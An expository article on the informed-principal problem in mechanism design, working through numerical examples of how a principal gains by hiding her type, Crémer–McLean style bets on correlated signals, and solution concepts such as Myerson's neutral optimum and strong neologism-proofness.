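Suppose the principal and the agent each own half of a good. The whole good is worth w to the principal and v to the agent, with both values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The payoffs below are gains over keeping those halves.

If the agent knows w, the principal does best to quote two prices. She offers to buy his half at a rate of w/2 for the whole good, and to sell him hers at a rate of (1 + w)/2. He sells if v is below w/2 and buys if v is above (1 + w)/2. The agents in between, who are always half of the total, do neither. She buys with probability w/2 and gains w/2 per unit on half a unit, which comes to w²/8. By the same reasoning, she expects (1 − w)²/8 from selling. Her total is

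(w² + (1 − w)²)/8.

In an ordinary sale, the buyer with the lowest value is always the hardest to attract, but here the hardest agent to attract depends on the principal's type. A principal with w = 0 only sells, at a price of 1/2 per unit, so agents with values below 1/2 gain nothing from dealing with her. A principal with w = 1 only buys, at the same price, so agents with values above 1/2 gain nothing.

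An agent with value 0.3 gains nothing from the principal with w = 0, but he gains 0.1 from the principal with w = 1, who pays him 0.25 for a half that he values at 0.15. An agent with value 0.7 gains 0.1 from the principal with w = 0 and nothing from the principal with w = 1. If the agent doesn't know which principal he faces, the principal can take back the 0.1 in the case where he would have gained it. She can also worsen his terms for one value of w if she improves them for the other.

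### A fee, a buyout option and a posted price

Mylovanov and Tröger show that the principal can do this with a three-stage mechanism. With uniform values and equal shares, it works as follows.

1. The agent pays a participation fee of 1/4 and provisionally receives the whole good.
2. The principal may take the whole good from him for 1/2.
3. The principal posts a price. If she has the good, she offers to sell it at (1 + w)/2. If the agent has it, she offers to buy it at w/2.

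The principal uses the buyout option if w is above 1/2 and is indifferent at w = 1/2. If she leaves the good with the agent, she offers him 1/4 for it. He accepts with probability 1/4, and she gains 1/4 when he does, so her expected gain is 1/16. If she uses the option, she pays exactly what the good is worth to her, then offers to sell it back to him at 3/4, and again expects to gain 1/16.

Now consider an agent whose value is between 1/4 and 3/4. He never trades at the last stage, because the principal never offers to buy at more than 1/4 or to sell at less than 3/4. Half the time he keeps the good, which is worth v, and half the time he receives 1/2. After the fee he expects

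v/2 + 1/4 − 1/4 = v/2,

which is what his original half is worth to him. He is just willing to take part. Agents with more extreme values do slightly better, because they sometimes gain at the last stage.

The agent with value 0.3 would refuse if he knew that w was below 1/2, because he would pay 0.25 to keep a good worth 0.3 and end up with 0.05 instead of 0.15. The agent with value 0.7 would refuse if he knew that w was above 1/2, because he would end up with 0.25 instead of 0.35. Each loses 0.1 in one case and gains 0.1 in the other.

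Once the agent has paid the fee, he only has to accept or reject a price, and his best choice depends only on his own value. According to the 2012 version of Mylovanov and Tröger's paper, the mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies but individually rational only in the Bayesian sense. The principal's entire gain comes from loosening the participation constraint, so she would lose money here by insisting on ex post participation, but not by insisting on dominant-strategy truth-telling.

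The cost can be large. A principal with w below 1/2 collects the fee of 1/4, expects w²/4 from buying the good back, and gives up a half share worth w/2 to her. Her gain is therefore

1/4 + w²/4 − w/2 = (1 − w)²/4.

For w above 1/2, the same calculation gives w²/4. The principal gets the average of these two expressions if the agent knows her type, and the larger of them if he doesn't.

| Principal's value w | Gain with w known | Gain with w hidden |
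|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Average over all w | 0.083 | 0.146 |

In the uniform case, the principal gives up 43% of her average gain by insisting on a dominant-strategy mechanism. Only the principal with w = 1/2 loses nothing. Mylovanov and Tröger prove that, beyond the uniform case, every type of principal but one strictly gains from hiding her information, as long as the agent's virtual values, both as a buyer and as a seller, rise with his value.

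The size of the loss depends on how evenly the parties share the good. With uniform values, the principal earns 1/12 on average when the agent knows her type, whatever α is. When he doesn't know it, the optimum pays her

1/12 + α(1 − α)/4.

The second term is zero when one party owns everything, the case in which Yilankaya showed that posted prices are optimal. It is largest when the parties own equal shares. Even if the other party owns only 10%, the principal gains 0.0225 by hiding her information, a little over a quarter of what she would earn by revealing it.

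Hiding w also changes who ends up with the good. When the agent knows w, half of all meetings end without a trade, but every trade moves the good to the party who values it more. In the three-stage mechanism, one party always ends up with the whole good, and sometimes it is the party who values it less. If w = 0.4 and v = 0.3, the principal offers only 0.2, and the agent keeps the good even though the principal values it more. Total gains are still higher, averaging 0.156 compared with 0.125 when the agent knows w, out of a possible 0.167. The agent's gain, however, falls from 0.042 to 0.010. A rule requiring dominant-strategy mechanisms would therefore protect the agent, but the principal would lose twice as much as the agent gained.

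### A supplier who doesn't know which technology will be cheaper

Mylovanov and Tröger credit Fleckinger (2007), *Informed Principal and Countervailing Incentives*, with the first example of this kind with private values and payoffs linear in money. The principal buys a good from an agent who privately knows his costs. One type of agent has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost, and the other has the reverse. Which type is cheaper depends on the quantity, which depends on the principal's private information about her demand.

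In an invented example, a supplier is equally likely to use machines, which cost him 14 to set up and 6 per unit, or to work by hand, which costs 8 per unit with no fixed cost. Handwork is cheaper below seven units and machines are cheaper above. The manufacturer's demand is equally likely to be low or high. Quantity y is worth 12y − y²/2 to her if her demand is low, and twice that if it is high.

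If she knew the supplier's technology, she would order six units from a supplier who uses machines and four from one who works by hand when demand is low, and nine and eight units respectively when demand is high. Suppose she orders these quantities based on the technology he reports, and pays him exactly what production would cost with that technology. An honest supplier then always breaks even. The table shows what he gains by lying.

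| | Demand is low | Demand is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses machines, claims handwork | −6 | 2 | −2 |
| Uses handwork, claims machines | 2 | −4 | −1 |

If the supplier knew the manufacturer's demand, he would want to lie about his technology when he works by hand and demand is low, or when he uses a machine and demand is high. If he doesn't know the demand, he tells the truth whichever technology he has. The manufacturer then gets the entire gain from trade, as if she could see his technology. Her expected gain is 6 when demand is low and 65.5 when it is high.

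Fleckinger gives the exact condition for this. The average quantity ordered from the supplier with the higher marginal cost must be at most the crossover quantity, and the average quantity ordered from the other must be at least that quantity. Here the averages are 6 and 7.5, and the crossover quantity is 7. The plan works whenever the supplier believes the probability of low demand is between 1/4 and 2/3.

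If the supplier knew the demand, the manufacturer would have to distort one of her orders. She would order seven units from the machine user when demand is low, and seven from the handworker when it is high. At seven units the two technologies cost the same, so a supplier gains nothing by claiming to use the other technology. Her expected profit would be 5.75 when demand is low and 65 when it is high. Insisting on dominant strategies therefore loses her 0.25 or 0.5, respectively, much less than the part-owner loses in the previous example.

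Fleckinger describes the gain as a softening of the truth-telling constraint, which is accurate for these payments. But she can arrange the payments differently:

| | Paid when demand is low | Paid when demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 48 for 6 units (cost 50) | 70 for 9 units (cost 68) |
| Handwork | 34 for 4 units (cost 32) | 62 for 8 units (cost 64) |

On average, each type of manufacturer still pays the same as before, and each type of supplier still receives the same. Now the supplier can't gain by lying even if he knows the demand. But the machine user loses 2 when demand is low and the handworker loses 2 when it is high, so each would refuse the contract if he knew demand was at that level. The manufacturer's gain now depends on the supplier not knowing demand when he decides whether to participate, rather than when he reports his type.

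This is an instance of the equivalence between Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms, which always holds when each agent has only two types. The manufacturer can satisfy either constraint for each of her types without losing profit, but she loses some profit if she satisfies both at once.

### When truth-telling holds only on average

In another example that Mylovanov and Tröger constructed in 2008, no rearrangement of payments helps. Agents with higher types find the principal's action more costly, so the agent will report honestly only if the action never increases with his reported type. A principal whose preferred rule violates this condition has to *bunch*, or treat a range of agent types alike.

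The principal has two possible types, and the agent's type can be any number between 0 and 1. One type of principal prefers an action that falls steadily from 0.51 for the lowest agent type to 0.49 for the highest. The other prefers an action that starts at 2.550, rises slightly to 2.558 at agent type 1/6, and then falls to 2.35. If the agent knew the principal's type, the second type of principal would have to bunch the lowest quarter of agent types.

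If the agent doesn't know which type of principal he faces, the requirement applies only to the average of the two types' rules. When the second type's probability is below about 0.8%, the steady fall in the first type's rule outweighs the small rise in the second's, so both can use their preferred rules. The second type strictly gains, and the first loses nothing because her own rule already met the requirement.

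The gains here come from loosening the truth-telling constraint. The equivalence theorems don't apply because the agent's payoff depends on both his type and its square, so agent types differ in more than one number. The example shows that such gains exist, but not that they matter much. The calculated loss from bunching is about 0.00001 on an expected payoff of roughly 62.5.

### Trading slack

In all these examples, one type of principal leaves the agent more than his constraints require, and another leaves him less. The first type supplies *slack* and the second uses it. Slack in a constraint is the amount by which a principal may violate it, so a participation slack of 1 allows her to leave the agent 1 worse off than if he had refused. The agent's constraints hold on average as long as the types of principal, weighted by probability, use no more slack than they supply.

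Maskin and Tirole modeled this as a market in their 1990 paper. The traders are the different types of principal, and the goods are slack on the agent's participation and truth-telling constraints. Each type starts with no slack, so she can buy it on one constraint only by selling it on another. At given prices, she chooses the combination she likes best among those she can trade for, and prices adjust until the market clears. Maskin and Tirole proved that, in their setting, the equilibrium outcomes of the mechanism-selection game are the competitive equilibria of this market.

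The company with two equal owners illustrates this. The principal values a half at 0 or 3, and the agent values a half at 1 or 2. When the principal with value 0 sells at a price of 1, the agent with value 2 gains 1 more than he needs to take part. The principal can't take back this gain without losing the agent with value 1. When the principal with value 3 buys at a price of 1 instead of 2, the agent with value 2 loses 1, which uses up 1 unit of slack in his participation constraint.

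If the principal has value 0 with probability 0.6, the supply of slack is 0.6 and the demand is 0.4, so its price is zero. The principal with value 0 then earns 1, the same as if the agent knew her type, while the principal with value 3 earns 2 instead of 1. If the probability is below one half, slack in the reluctant agent's participation constraint is in excess supply instead, and the gain goes to the principal with value 0. Mylovanov and Tröger (2009) had to extend the 1990 market to cover such cases, by allowing trade in slack on every constraint and letting some prices be zero.

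### Why linear money leaves nothing to trade

Maskin and Tirole's setting has one agent, who is either strong or weak. The strong type does better than the weak type at every outcome, so only two constraints matter. The weak agent must be willing to take part, and the strong agent must not want to pose as weak.

Suppose that payoffs are linear in money and that the agent is strong with probability p. If the principal has one unit of slack in the weak agent's participation constraint, she can charge the weak agent 1 more. This lowers the strong agent's gain from posing as weak by 1, so she can charge him 1 more as well. The slack is worth 1 to her because she collects the extra 1 from either type. One unit of slack in the strong agent's truth-telling constraint lets her charge only the strong agent 1 more, so it is worth p.

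Neither figure depends on the principal's type, so every type would exchange one unit of truth-telling slack for p units of participation slack, and no type gains by trading at that rate. This explains Maskin and Tirole's finding that, when payoffs are linear in money, the principal does equally well whether or not the agent knows her type. It also explains why she loses nothing by using a dominant-strategy mechanism in that case.

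If money doesn't enter payoffs linearly, the types usually value slack at different rates. Suppose that the agent is risk-averse and that it costs the principal s² to give him s units of satisfaction through money. At the margin, taking back a unit of satisfaction then saves her 2s, so it saves more from an agent to whom she is already giving a lot. Let the agent be strong or weak with equal probability, and let two equally likely types of principal, A and B, be giving him these amounts:

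| | Satisfaction given to weak agent | Satisfaction given to strong agent | Worth of participation slack | Worth of truth-telling slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Principal B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Principal A's participation slack is worth (4 + 8)/2 = 6 per unit, because she saves on both agents, and her truth-telling slack is worth 8/2 = 4. The corresponding values for principal B are 9 and 5. If B gives A a small amount e of truth-telling slack in exchange for 0.6e of participation slack, A gains 4e and gives up 3.6e, while B gains 5.4e and gives up 5e. Both are better off by 0.4e, and the agent's two constraints still hold on average, so he is willing to take part and report honestly.

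If the agent knew which principal he faced, a strong agent would want to pose as weak with A, and a weak agent would refuse to take part with B. The trade between the principals loosens a different constraint for each of them. A principal who insists on dominant strategies has to satisfy every constraint by herself, which rules out the trade.

The two rates would be equal only by coincidence, and in this sense Maskin and Tirole say that the principal *generically* does strictly better when the agent doesn't know her type. The result holds for almost all payoff functions of the kind they study, with linear money as an important exception. But the gain can be small. If the agent is nearly risk-neutral, the rates are nearly equal and there is little to trade. Mylovanov and Tröger (2009) give the general test for whether a principal can gain by hiding her type. If the agent knew her type, each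 of his constraints would have a *shadow price*, the rate at which her payoff would rise if the constraint were relaxed slightly. The types have no reason to trade when one set of shadow prices works for all of them, once each type's prices are rescaled by a common factor.

Maskin and Tirole's result for linear money rests on assumptions that the earlier examples drop. In Fleckinger's example, the constraint that binds changes with the principal's type because neither supplier has the lower cost at every quantity. The binding constraint also changes with the principal's type in the example of the two part-owners. Maskin and Tirole also assumed that the agent has only two types, and wrote that this restriction "is not essential". Mylovanov and Tröger's bunching example meets all the other assumptions of the linear-money result, but its agent has a continuum of types, and the principal gains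 by hiding her type. Bunching never arises in the linear-money case when the agent has two types. When the agent has more, the requirement that the action never rise with the agent's type can bind for one type of principal and not for another, so the principal's types can share slack in this constraint too.

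## What changes when the principal's information is correlated with the agents'?

In the last section's examples, types were independent, so neither side's type gave any information about the other's. In practice, a principal's private information is often about the agents. Skreta (2008), in *On the Informed Seller Problem*, gives the example of a company sale in which prospective buyers submit non-binding bids before the auction, so the seller knows more about each buyer's willingness to pay than his competitors do. When types are *correlated* like this, the seller can make payments depend on her information, and buyers with different values will expect to pay different amounts under the same rules.

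### A bet on the seller's signal

Suppose a buyer values a good at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the good costs the seller nothing. The seller gets a signal, low or high, that matches the buyer's value with probability 3/4. She offers the good at a price of 1 to a buyer who also accepts a bet in which he pays a fee of 1.5 if the signal is high and gets a rebate of 0.5 if it is low.

| Buyer's value | Chance of a high signal | Expected cost of the bet | Expected total payment |
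|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.375 − 0.375 = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1.125 − 0.125 = 1 | 2 |

Both types of buyer break even, and the seller earns the whole surplus, 1.5 on average. The buyer can't influence the signal and has nothing to report, so he can't gain by lying. But he takes part only because he doesn't know the signal. If he knew it was high, he would refuse to pay the total price of 2.5, whatever his value.

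A seller who insists on ex post participation can still use the signal to set a price. After a high signal she charges 2, sells with probability 3/4 and earns 1.5. After a low signal she charges 1 and always sells. Her average profit is 1.25, compared with 1 without the signal.

### Bets on another bidder's report

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 how a seller with no information of her own can use such bets. If the bidders' values are correlated, one bidder's report can serve as the signal about another's value.

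Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, equally likely, and their values match with probability 3/4. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 1 gains nothing, and a bidder with value 2 gains 1 if the other's value is 1, or 1/4 on average. The seller also charges each bidder 0.375 if the other reports 2 and pays him 0.125 if the other reports 1. This costs a bidder with value 1 nothing on average and a bidder with value 2 exactly 1/4. The seller's expected revenue rises from 1.375 to 1.625, the average of the higher value. A bidder's own report doesn't affect these extra payments, so truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy. But if both values are 2, each bidder loses 0.375, so the scheme satisfies interim but not ex post participation.

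The bets work only if the types' beliefs differ enough. In the example with one buyer, a third type might value the good at 1.2 and think the two signals equally likely. His beliefs are an even mixture of the other two types' beliefs, so any terms that cost him 1.2 on average would cost the other two a combined 2.4 on average. Their values add up to 3, so at least one of them would gain by taking his terms. Crémer and McLean's condition for full extraction excludes such mixtures.

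Dominant strategies require a stronger condition, because the same bet has to suit every type. If the third type's value were 1.8, the seller could still take the whole surplus by using a different bet for each reported value. With the single bet above, that type would expect to pay 1.5 and keep a surplus of 0.3.

### When only the seller sees the signal

The seller collects 2.5 if she announces a high signal and 0.5 if she announces a low one. Unless someone can check the signal, she will always announce a high one, and buyers who foresee this will refuse to take part. The seller in the two-bidder auction faces the same temptation if she alone sees the bids, since she could tell each bidder that the other had reported 2. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* finds that when the principal can exploit private messages from the agents, correlation still helps her extract more of the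 surplus, but not all of it.

Posted prices don't create this temptation. After a low signal, the seller earns 1 by charging 1 and only 0.5 by charging 2. After a high signal, she earns 1.5 by charging 2 and only 1 by charging 1. She can earn the higher profit in each case whatever the buyer believes, as in an ordinary sale.

She may be able to do better by betting with the good instead of with money. Suppose she offers the buyer two options:

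- pay 2 and get the good for certain;
- pay 0.8 and get the good for certain if the signal is low, but only with probability 1/5 if it is high.

A buyer with value 1 expects to get the good with probability 0.8 from the cheaper option, so he breaks even. A buyer with value 2 expects to get the good from that option with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.8 to him. He breaks even on both options, so he is willing to take the first. The seller has no reason to lie, because she collects the same payment whatever signal she announces and delivery costs her nothing.

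| Mechanism | Profit after a low signal | Profit after a high signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Bet with the good | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Bet with money, signal verifiable | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If the buyer keeps his prior belief and nobody can verify the signal, the seller can earn at most 1.4 on average. She loses 0.1 of the surplus because she sometimes withholds the good from a buyer who values it. Truth-telling is also not a dominant strategy in the mechanism that earns 1.4, since a buyer with value 2 who knew that the signal was low would take the cheaper option.

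### One agent

*Informed Principal with Correlation* (Cella, working paper 2006, journal version 2008) studies a principal and an agent with two types each, private values and payoffs linear in money. In this setting, the principal gains nothing by hiding her type when types are independent, because all her types value slack in the agent's constraints at the same rate. Correlation makes these rates differ.

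Suppose principals A and B are equally likely. A thinks the agent is strong with probability 3/4, and B thinks so with probability 1/4. A unit of participation slack is still worth 1 to either principal. A unit of truth-telling slack is still worth the probability that the agent is strong, which is now 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

The agent's beliefs also affect the rate at which principal types A and B can exchange slack. A strong agent thinks A is three times as likely as B, so if A gives up 1 unit of truth-telling slack, B can use 3. This lowers A's payoff by 0.75 and raises B's by 0.75. A weak agent thinks B is three times as likely as A, so if B gives up 0.5 units of participation slack, A can use 1.5. This raises A's payoff by 1.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. Overall, A gains 0.75 and B gains 0.25. These gains come entirely out of the agent's payoff, since the quantities that the principal and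 agent trade stay the same.

In Cella's numerical example, a seller's cost is 0 or 1.5 and a buyer's value is 1 or 3. A low cost goes with a low value, and a high cost with a high value, with probability 3/4. If the buyer knew the cost, the low-cost seller would charge 1 and earn 1, and the high-cost seller would charge 3 and earn 1.125. By hiding her cost, the seller can instead use these payments:

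| | Seller's cost is 0 | Seller's cost is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value is 1 | 0.80, gets the good | 0.60, gets nothing |
| Buyer's value is 3 | 2.70, gets the good | 2.97, gets the good |

The low-cost seller now earns 1.275 and the high-cost seller about 1.25. The expected payoff of a buyer with value 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Neither type of seller gains by misreporting her cost. Cella argues that such outcomes are equilibria, because after any other proposal the buyer can hold a belief under which neither type of seller does better.

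Cella also writes that the principal's own truth-telling constraints prevent her from taking the whole surplus, which is true in the signal example but not in this one. Suppose the seller charges 3 for the good, or 0.75 for the right to get it only if her cost is low. A buyer with value 1 takes the second option and breaks even, since he gets the good with probability 3/4. A buyer with value 3 would also break even on that option, so he pays 3 for certain delivery. Both types of seller earn 1.3125, which is the entire surplus. The low-cost seller gains nothing by misreporting her cost, and the high-cost seller would lose by having to deliver to more buyers. Withholding the good loses no surplus, because the high-cost seller shouldn't sell to a buyer with value 1.

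### Several agents

When money stays among the players, one of them has to collect the losses on each bet. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, point out that this player may "rig the lottery" by misreporting her type so that an honest player appears to have lied. Paying the losses to a player whose report doesn't affect the bet removes this temptation, but if that player's type is correlated with the others' types, some of her types may expect to lose money and refuse to take part.

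The *identifiability* condition requires that whenever the overall pattern of reports differs from the one honesty would produce, there is a player and a report of hers such that she couldn't have caused the pattern by lying on her own. The mechanism can pay the penalties to players in that position, so nobody gains by making others look dishonest.

Identifiability fails when there are only two players with equal numbers of types, as in the signal example. With three or more players, including the principal, it holds for almost all probability distributions if no player has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. With exactly three players, at least one must also have three types. If each has two, identifiability holds for 88% of distributions. Kosenok and Severinov prove that when identifiability or Crémer and McLean's condition fails, there are payoffs for which no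 mechanism can be efficient, acceptable to everyone and balanced in every case.

Severinov (2008), in *An efficient solution to the informed principal problem*, shows that under both conditions the mechanism-selection game has an efficient equilibrium in which the principal gets the entire surplus. Each type of principal gets all the surplus expected given her type. In the signal example this would mean 1.25 after a low signal and 1.75 after a high one. The seller could achieve this if the signal were verifiable, by offering the buyer a different bet for each report:

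| Buyer reports | Pays after a low signal | Pays after a high signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Each type of buyer breaks even and has no reason to lie. Severinov shows that a principal with enough other players gets the same payoff without verification, because the players' reports can be checked against one another. He also finds that, under his conditions, this is the only outcome that is a neutral optimum in Myerson's sense.

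### Signals that the buyers know

In Skreta's model, the seller has a signal about each buyer's value, and each buyer knows the signal about himself but not those about his competitors. If a buyer reports his signal honestly, the seller can't lie about it undetected, so her truth-telling constraints don't bind.

The seller first decides what to tell the buyers about each other, publicly or privately, and then chooses an auction. Skreta finds that if values are private and independent, the seller's expected revenue is the same whatever she discloses. Private disclosures can make the buyers' beliefs correlated, but two buyers with the same signal and different values still hold the same beliefs about everyone else, so the seller can't separate them with a bet about the others. A buyer also accepts a bet only if he expects at least to break even, and since he and the seller start from a common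 prior, the seller can't profit from it on average.

The best auction is then a dominant-strategy mechanism. Suppose two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller learns only whether each is above or below 0.5. Myerson's formula gives a reserve of 0.25 if both are below and 0.5 if both are above. If one is above and one below, the bidder above 0.5 wins only if his value is at least 0.25 higher than the other's. These rules work whatever the bidders know about the signals.

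The result changes when bidders' values depend on each other's information or when there are several goods, because disclosure can reduce revenue. The seller then does best to reveal nothing, since a better-informed buyer has more ways to deviate profitably. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber reached the opposite conclusion in 1982, but they took the auction rules as given and assumed that the buyers' information was positively related.

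### Large bets and fragile beliefs

The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. If the signal in the first example is right with probability a, the fee must be a/(2a − 1) and the rebate (1 − a)/(2a − 1). At 51% accuracy, the fee is 25.5 and the rebate 24.5, for a good worth at most 2. The seller would still earn 1.5, but at 50% accuracy she would earn only 1. With posted prices she earns a + 1/2, so her profit falls smoothly from 1.25 at 75% accuracy to 1.01 at 51%.

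Kosenok and Severinov's results have the same discontinuity. In their example with two buyers and two sellers, efficient trade can be impossible when types are independent, but it becomes possible if any positive amount of probability moves from the least favourable combination of types to the most favourable.

Few buyers could or would risk 25.5 on a purchase worth 2. *Limited liability*, a limit on what a buyer can lose, restricts the bets directly. If the buyer in the original example can't lose more than 0.75, the seller has to halve the bet and earns 1.25 on average, no more than from posted prices. A buyer who dislikes risk would also demand compensation for taking the bet.

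The bets also require the seller to know exactly what each type of buyer believes. At 51% accuracy, a buyer who overestimates the chance of a high signal by one percentage point expects to pay 0.5 more, so she refuses. The worst-case arguments for dominant strategies address this kind of dependence on knowing buyers' beliefs.

Skreta also objects, drawing on work by Zvika Neeman and Aviad Heifetz, that buyers with different values may hold the same beliefs. If some buyers with value 2 had the same beliefs about the signal as buyers with value 1, they would expect to pay 1 and keep a surplus of 1. For some markets, Kosenok and Severinov defend the assumption that each value comes with its own beliefs. For example, a firm's private estimate of the minerals under a tract of land determines both the profit it expects and what it believes about its competitors.

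### Disclosing a prediction to make it credible

Sellers now use machine learning to predict what each buyer will pay, which gives them a private signal correlated with the buyer's value. Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Randomly Wrong Signals*, study predictions that are sometimes "hallucinations", meaning plausible numbers unrelated to that value. They show that a seller who keeps the prediction secret can take essentially the whole surplus from a buyer whose value is 1 or 2. If half the predictions are hallucinations and the rest are exact, the prediction is right with probability 3/4, so the numbers match the signal example.

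Lobel and colleagues reject these schemes as "highly non-credible" because payments depend on a signal that the buyer can't check. They instead require the seller to disclose the prediction, which lowers her profit from 1.5 to 1.25 in the signal example.

The best mechanism for one buyer is then a posted price. Suppose his value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prediction is exact one time in five and otherwise a random number from the same range. If the prediction is below 0.25, the seller should ignore it and charge 0.5, the best price without a prediction. She should charge the predicted value if it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and 0.625 if it is higher. Charging a higher prediction in full would lose too many sales when the prediction is wrong.

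With several buyers, the best mechanism with disclosure is an auction in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Lobel and colleagues show that this is a dominant-strategy mechanism when predictions are either exact or hallucinations. Bidders don't have to know the predictions to bid truthfully, so the seller need only announce the allocation and payment rules. She also can't gain by misreporting the predictions, because she could already choose the auction for any other set of predictions, and it would earn no more on average.

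## Which Bayesian mechanism would an informed principal propose?

In the sale to one buyer, equilibrium alone determined what each type of seller earns. This is unusual, because the mechanism-selection game often has many equilibria and different types of principal prefer different ones. Economists have therefore proposed criteria for choosing among them. *Informed Information Design* (Skreta and Koessler, 2022) compares several of these criteria and includes examples that show why they are needed.

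### How little equilibrium rules out

Skreta and Koessler's principal decides what the agents learn but can't fix payments or outcomes. To illustrate one of their examples, suppose an adviser knows whether a project is good, while her client thinks the chance is 1/6. She can propose any test of the project but can't falsify the result. How much the client then spends on her services depends on how likely he thinks the project is to be good.

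| Client's estimate that the project is good | Adviser earns |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0 |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | 2 |
| From 2/3 to 4/5 | 3 |
| Above 4/5 | 0 |

If the client believes the project is good with probability above 4/5, he goes ahead without her. The test that maximizes her average earnings always passes a good project and passes a bad one with probability 2/5. A pass raises the client's estimate to 1/3, so she earns 2 if the project is good, 0.8 on average if it is bad, and 1 on average overall.

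In another equilibrium, she proposes a fully revealing test and earns nothing whether the project is good or bad. Suppose that any other proposal makes the client certain that the project is bad. A result that a bad project could produce doesn't change his mind, and a result that only a good project could produce makes him certain that it is good. Either way he spends nothing. This deters every deviation, so any test can be an equilibrium proposal. The intuitive criterion doesn't remove the worst equilibrium, because both types of adviser could gain from another test under some beliefs, and neither would gain if the client became certain.

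*Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) describes all the equilibria for a principal who can choose only how the players communicate, such as a platform operator or a diplomat. The players can lie to her communication device and ignore its recommendations. An outcome that some device can produce is an equilibrium outcome if and only if every type of principal does at least as well as in some equilibrium without communication, at some belief about her type. After an unexpected proposal, the players can ignore the device and play that equilibrium. Agents can't ignore an enforceable contract in this way, so informed-principal problems with such contracts are harder to describe completely.

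### Myerson's core and neutral optimum

Myerson defined an *expectational equilibrium* as a truthful direct mechanism that all types can propose in equilibrium. This definition still allows the pessimistic reactions in the adviser example.

His *core* instead considers what groups of types could achieve together. A rival mechanism upsets the proposed one if it is feasible when the agents learn only that the principal's type is in the set of types that would gain from the rival, and also when they learn only that her type is in a larger set containing that one, for every such larger set. In each case, the agents keep their prior odds among the types in the set. A mechanism is in the core if no rival upsets it.

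A core mechanism always exists in Myerson's finite problems, but it may not be an equilibrium. In an example from Skreta and Koessler, the principal has type X with probability 3/4 and type Y otherwise, and the agent chooses left or right. Type X earns 3 from left and nothing from right, while type Y earns 1 from right and nothing from left. The agent prefers right if the type is X and left if it is Y.

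The best mechanism on average always recommends left for type Y and recommends it a third of the time for type X. Type X earns 1 and type Y earns 0, and this mechanism is in the core. But the principal could propose to reveal nothing. If the agent then chose left with probability β, type X would earn 3β and type Y would earn 1 − β. Type X gains if β is above 1/3, and type Y gains if β is below 1, so for any β at least one type wants to deviate.

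The core can also change when a type splits into two types with identical payoffs. In the adviser example, let the prior chance of a good project be 1/3. Revealing nothing earns the adviser 2 whether the project is good or bad, and is in the core. Now suppose that an adviser with a bad project also privately sees a coin toss that lands heads with probability 1/4. Among advisers who have good projects or saw heads, two-thirds have good projects. This group could earn 3 each by separating themselves from the rest, so revealing nothing is no longer in the core, although nobody's payoffs have changed.

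For his main solution, the *neutral optimum*, Myerson considered all reasonable theories of which mechanisms the principal's types would reject. A theory specifies, for each problem, which lists of payoffs to the principal's types it blocks. He imposed four conditions:

- if a theory blocks a list, it also blocks any list that pays every type less;
- if it blocks a list, it also blocks all lists sufficiently close to it;
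- if it blocks a list, it still blocks it when the principal gains additional enforceable options;
- it never blocks a strong solution.

A neutral optimum is a feasible mechanism that no theory satisfying these conditions blocks. Myerson proved that neutral optima exist and that each is both an expectational equilibrium and a core mechanism. Neutral optima also resolve conflicts between types without comparing their payoffs in a common unit. But they are hard to compute, so most later researchers have used other criteria.

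### Criteria for private values

Maskin and Tirole (1990) define a *strong unconstrained Pareto optimum* as a mechanism that is feasible at the prior and that no other mechanism improves on at any belief about the principal's type. A mechanism improves on another if it is feasible at some belief and gives every type of the principal at least as high a payoff and some type a higher one. If that belief rules out some types, it must give every type a higher payoff. Strong unconstrained Pareto optima exist in the paper's private-values setting, where they correspond to equilibria of the market for slack.

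Without money, such mechanisms may not exist. In a simpler version of the adviser example, the adviser earns 2 if the client's estimate is at least 1/3, and nothing otherwise. At a prior of 1/6 she can't earn 2 in both cases, but at a belief of 1/3 she can, by revealing nothing. This rival mechanism is better for her than any mechanism feasible at the prior.

Mylovanov and Tröger's *strong neologism-proofness* (2012) avoids this problem by restricting the beliefs that can accompany a rival mechanism. The belief must assign zero probability to any type who would lose from the rival, and to any type who already earns the most she could from any outcome. A mechanism is strongly neologism-proof if it is feasible at the prior and, under every such belief, no rival benefits any type with positive probability. In the simplified example, an adviser with a good project already earns 2 under the best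 test, so the client can't attribute a rival proposal to her, and the rival fails.

The existence of a strongly neologism-proof mechanism still depends on private values. Skreta and Koessler describe a case like the simplified one, except that the adviser with a good project would earn more from an action that the client never wants to take. Because she no longer earns her highest possible payoff, the client can attribute the rival to her, and no strongly neologism-proof mechanism exists. With private values and finitely many types, one does exist as long as some rule strictly satisfies all the agents' conditions.

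### The ex-ante optimality theorem

Mylovanov and Tröger (2014) proved that, with independent private values and payoffs linear in money, every strongly neologism-proof mechanism is ex-ante optimal. Such a mechanism exists under weak conditions and is an equilibrium, so the principal can earn as much on average as if she had chosen the mechanism before learning her type.

Their proof uses the fact that a mechanism feasible at the prior is strongly neologism-proof if and only if it meets a condition at every belief about the principal's type. The average of its payoffs to the principal's types, weighted by that belief, must at least equal the highest such average that any mechanism can attain at that belief.

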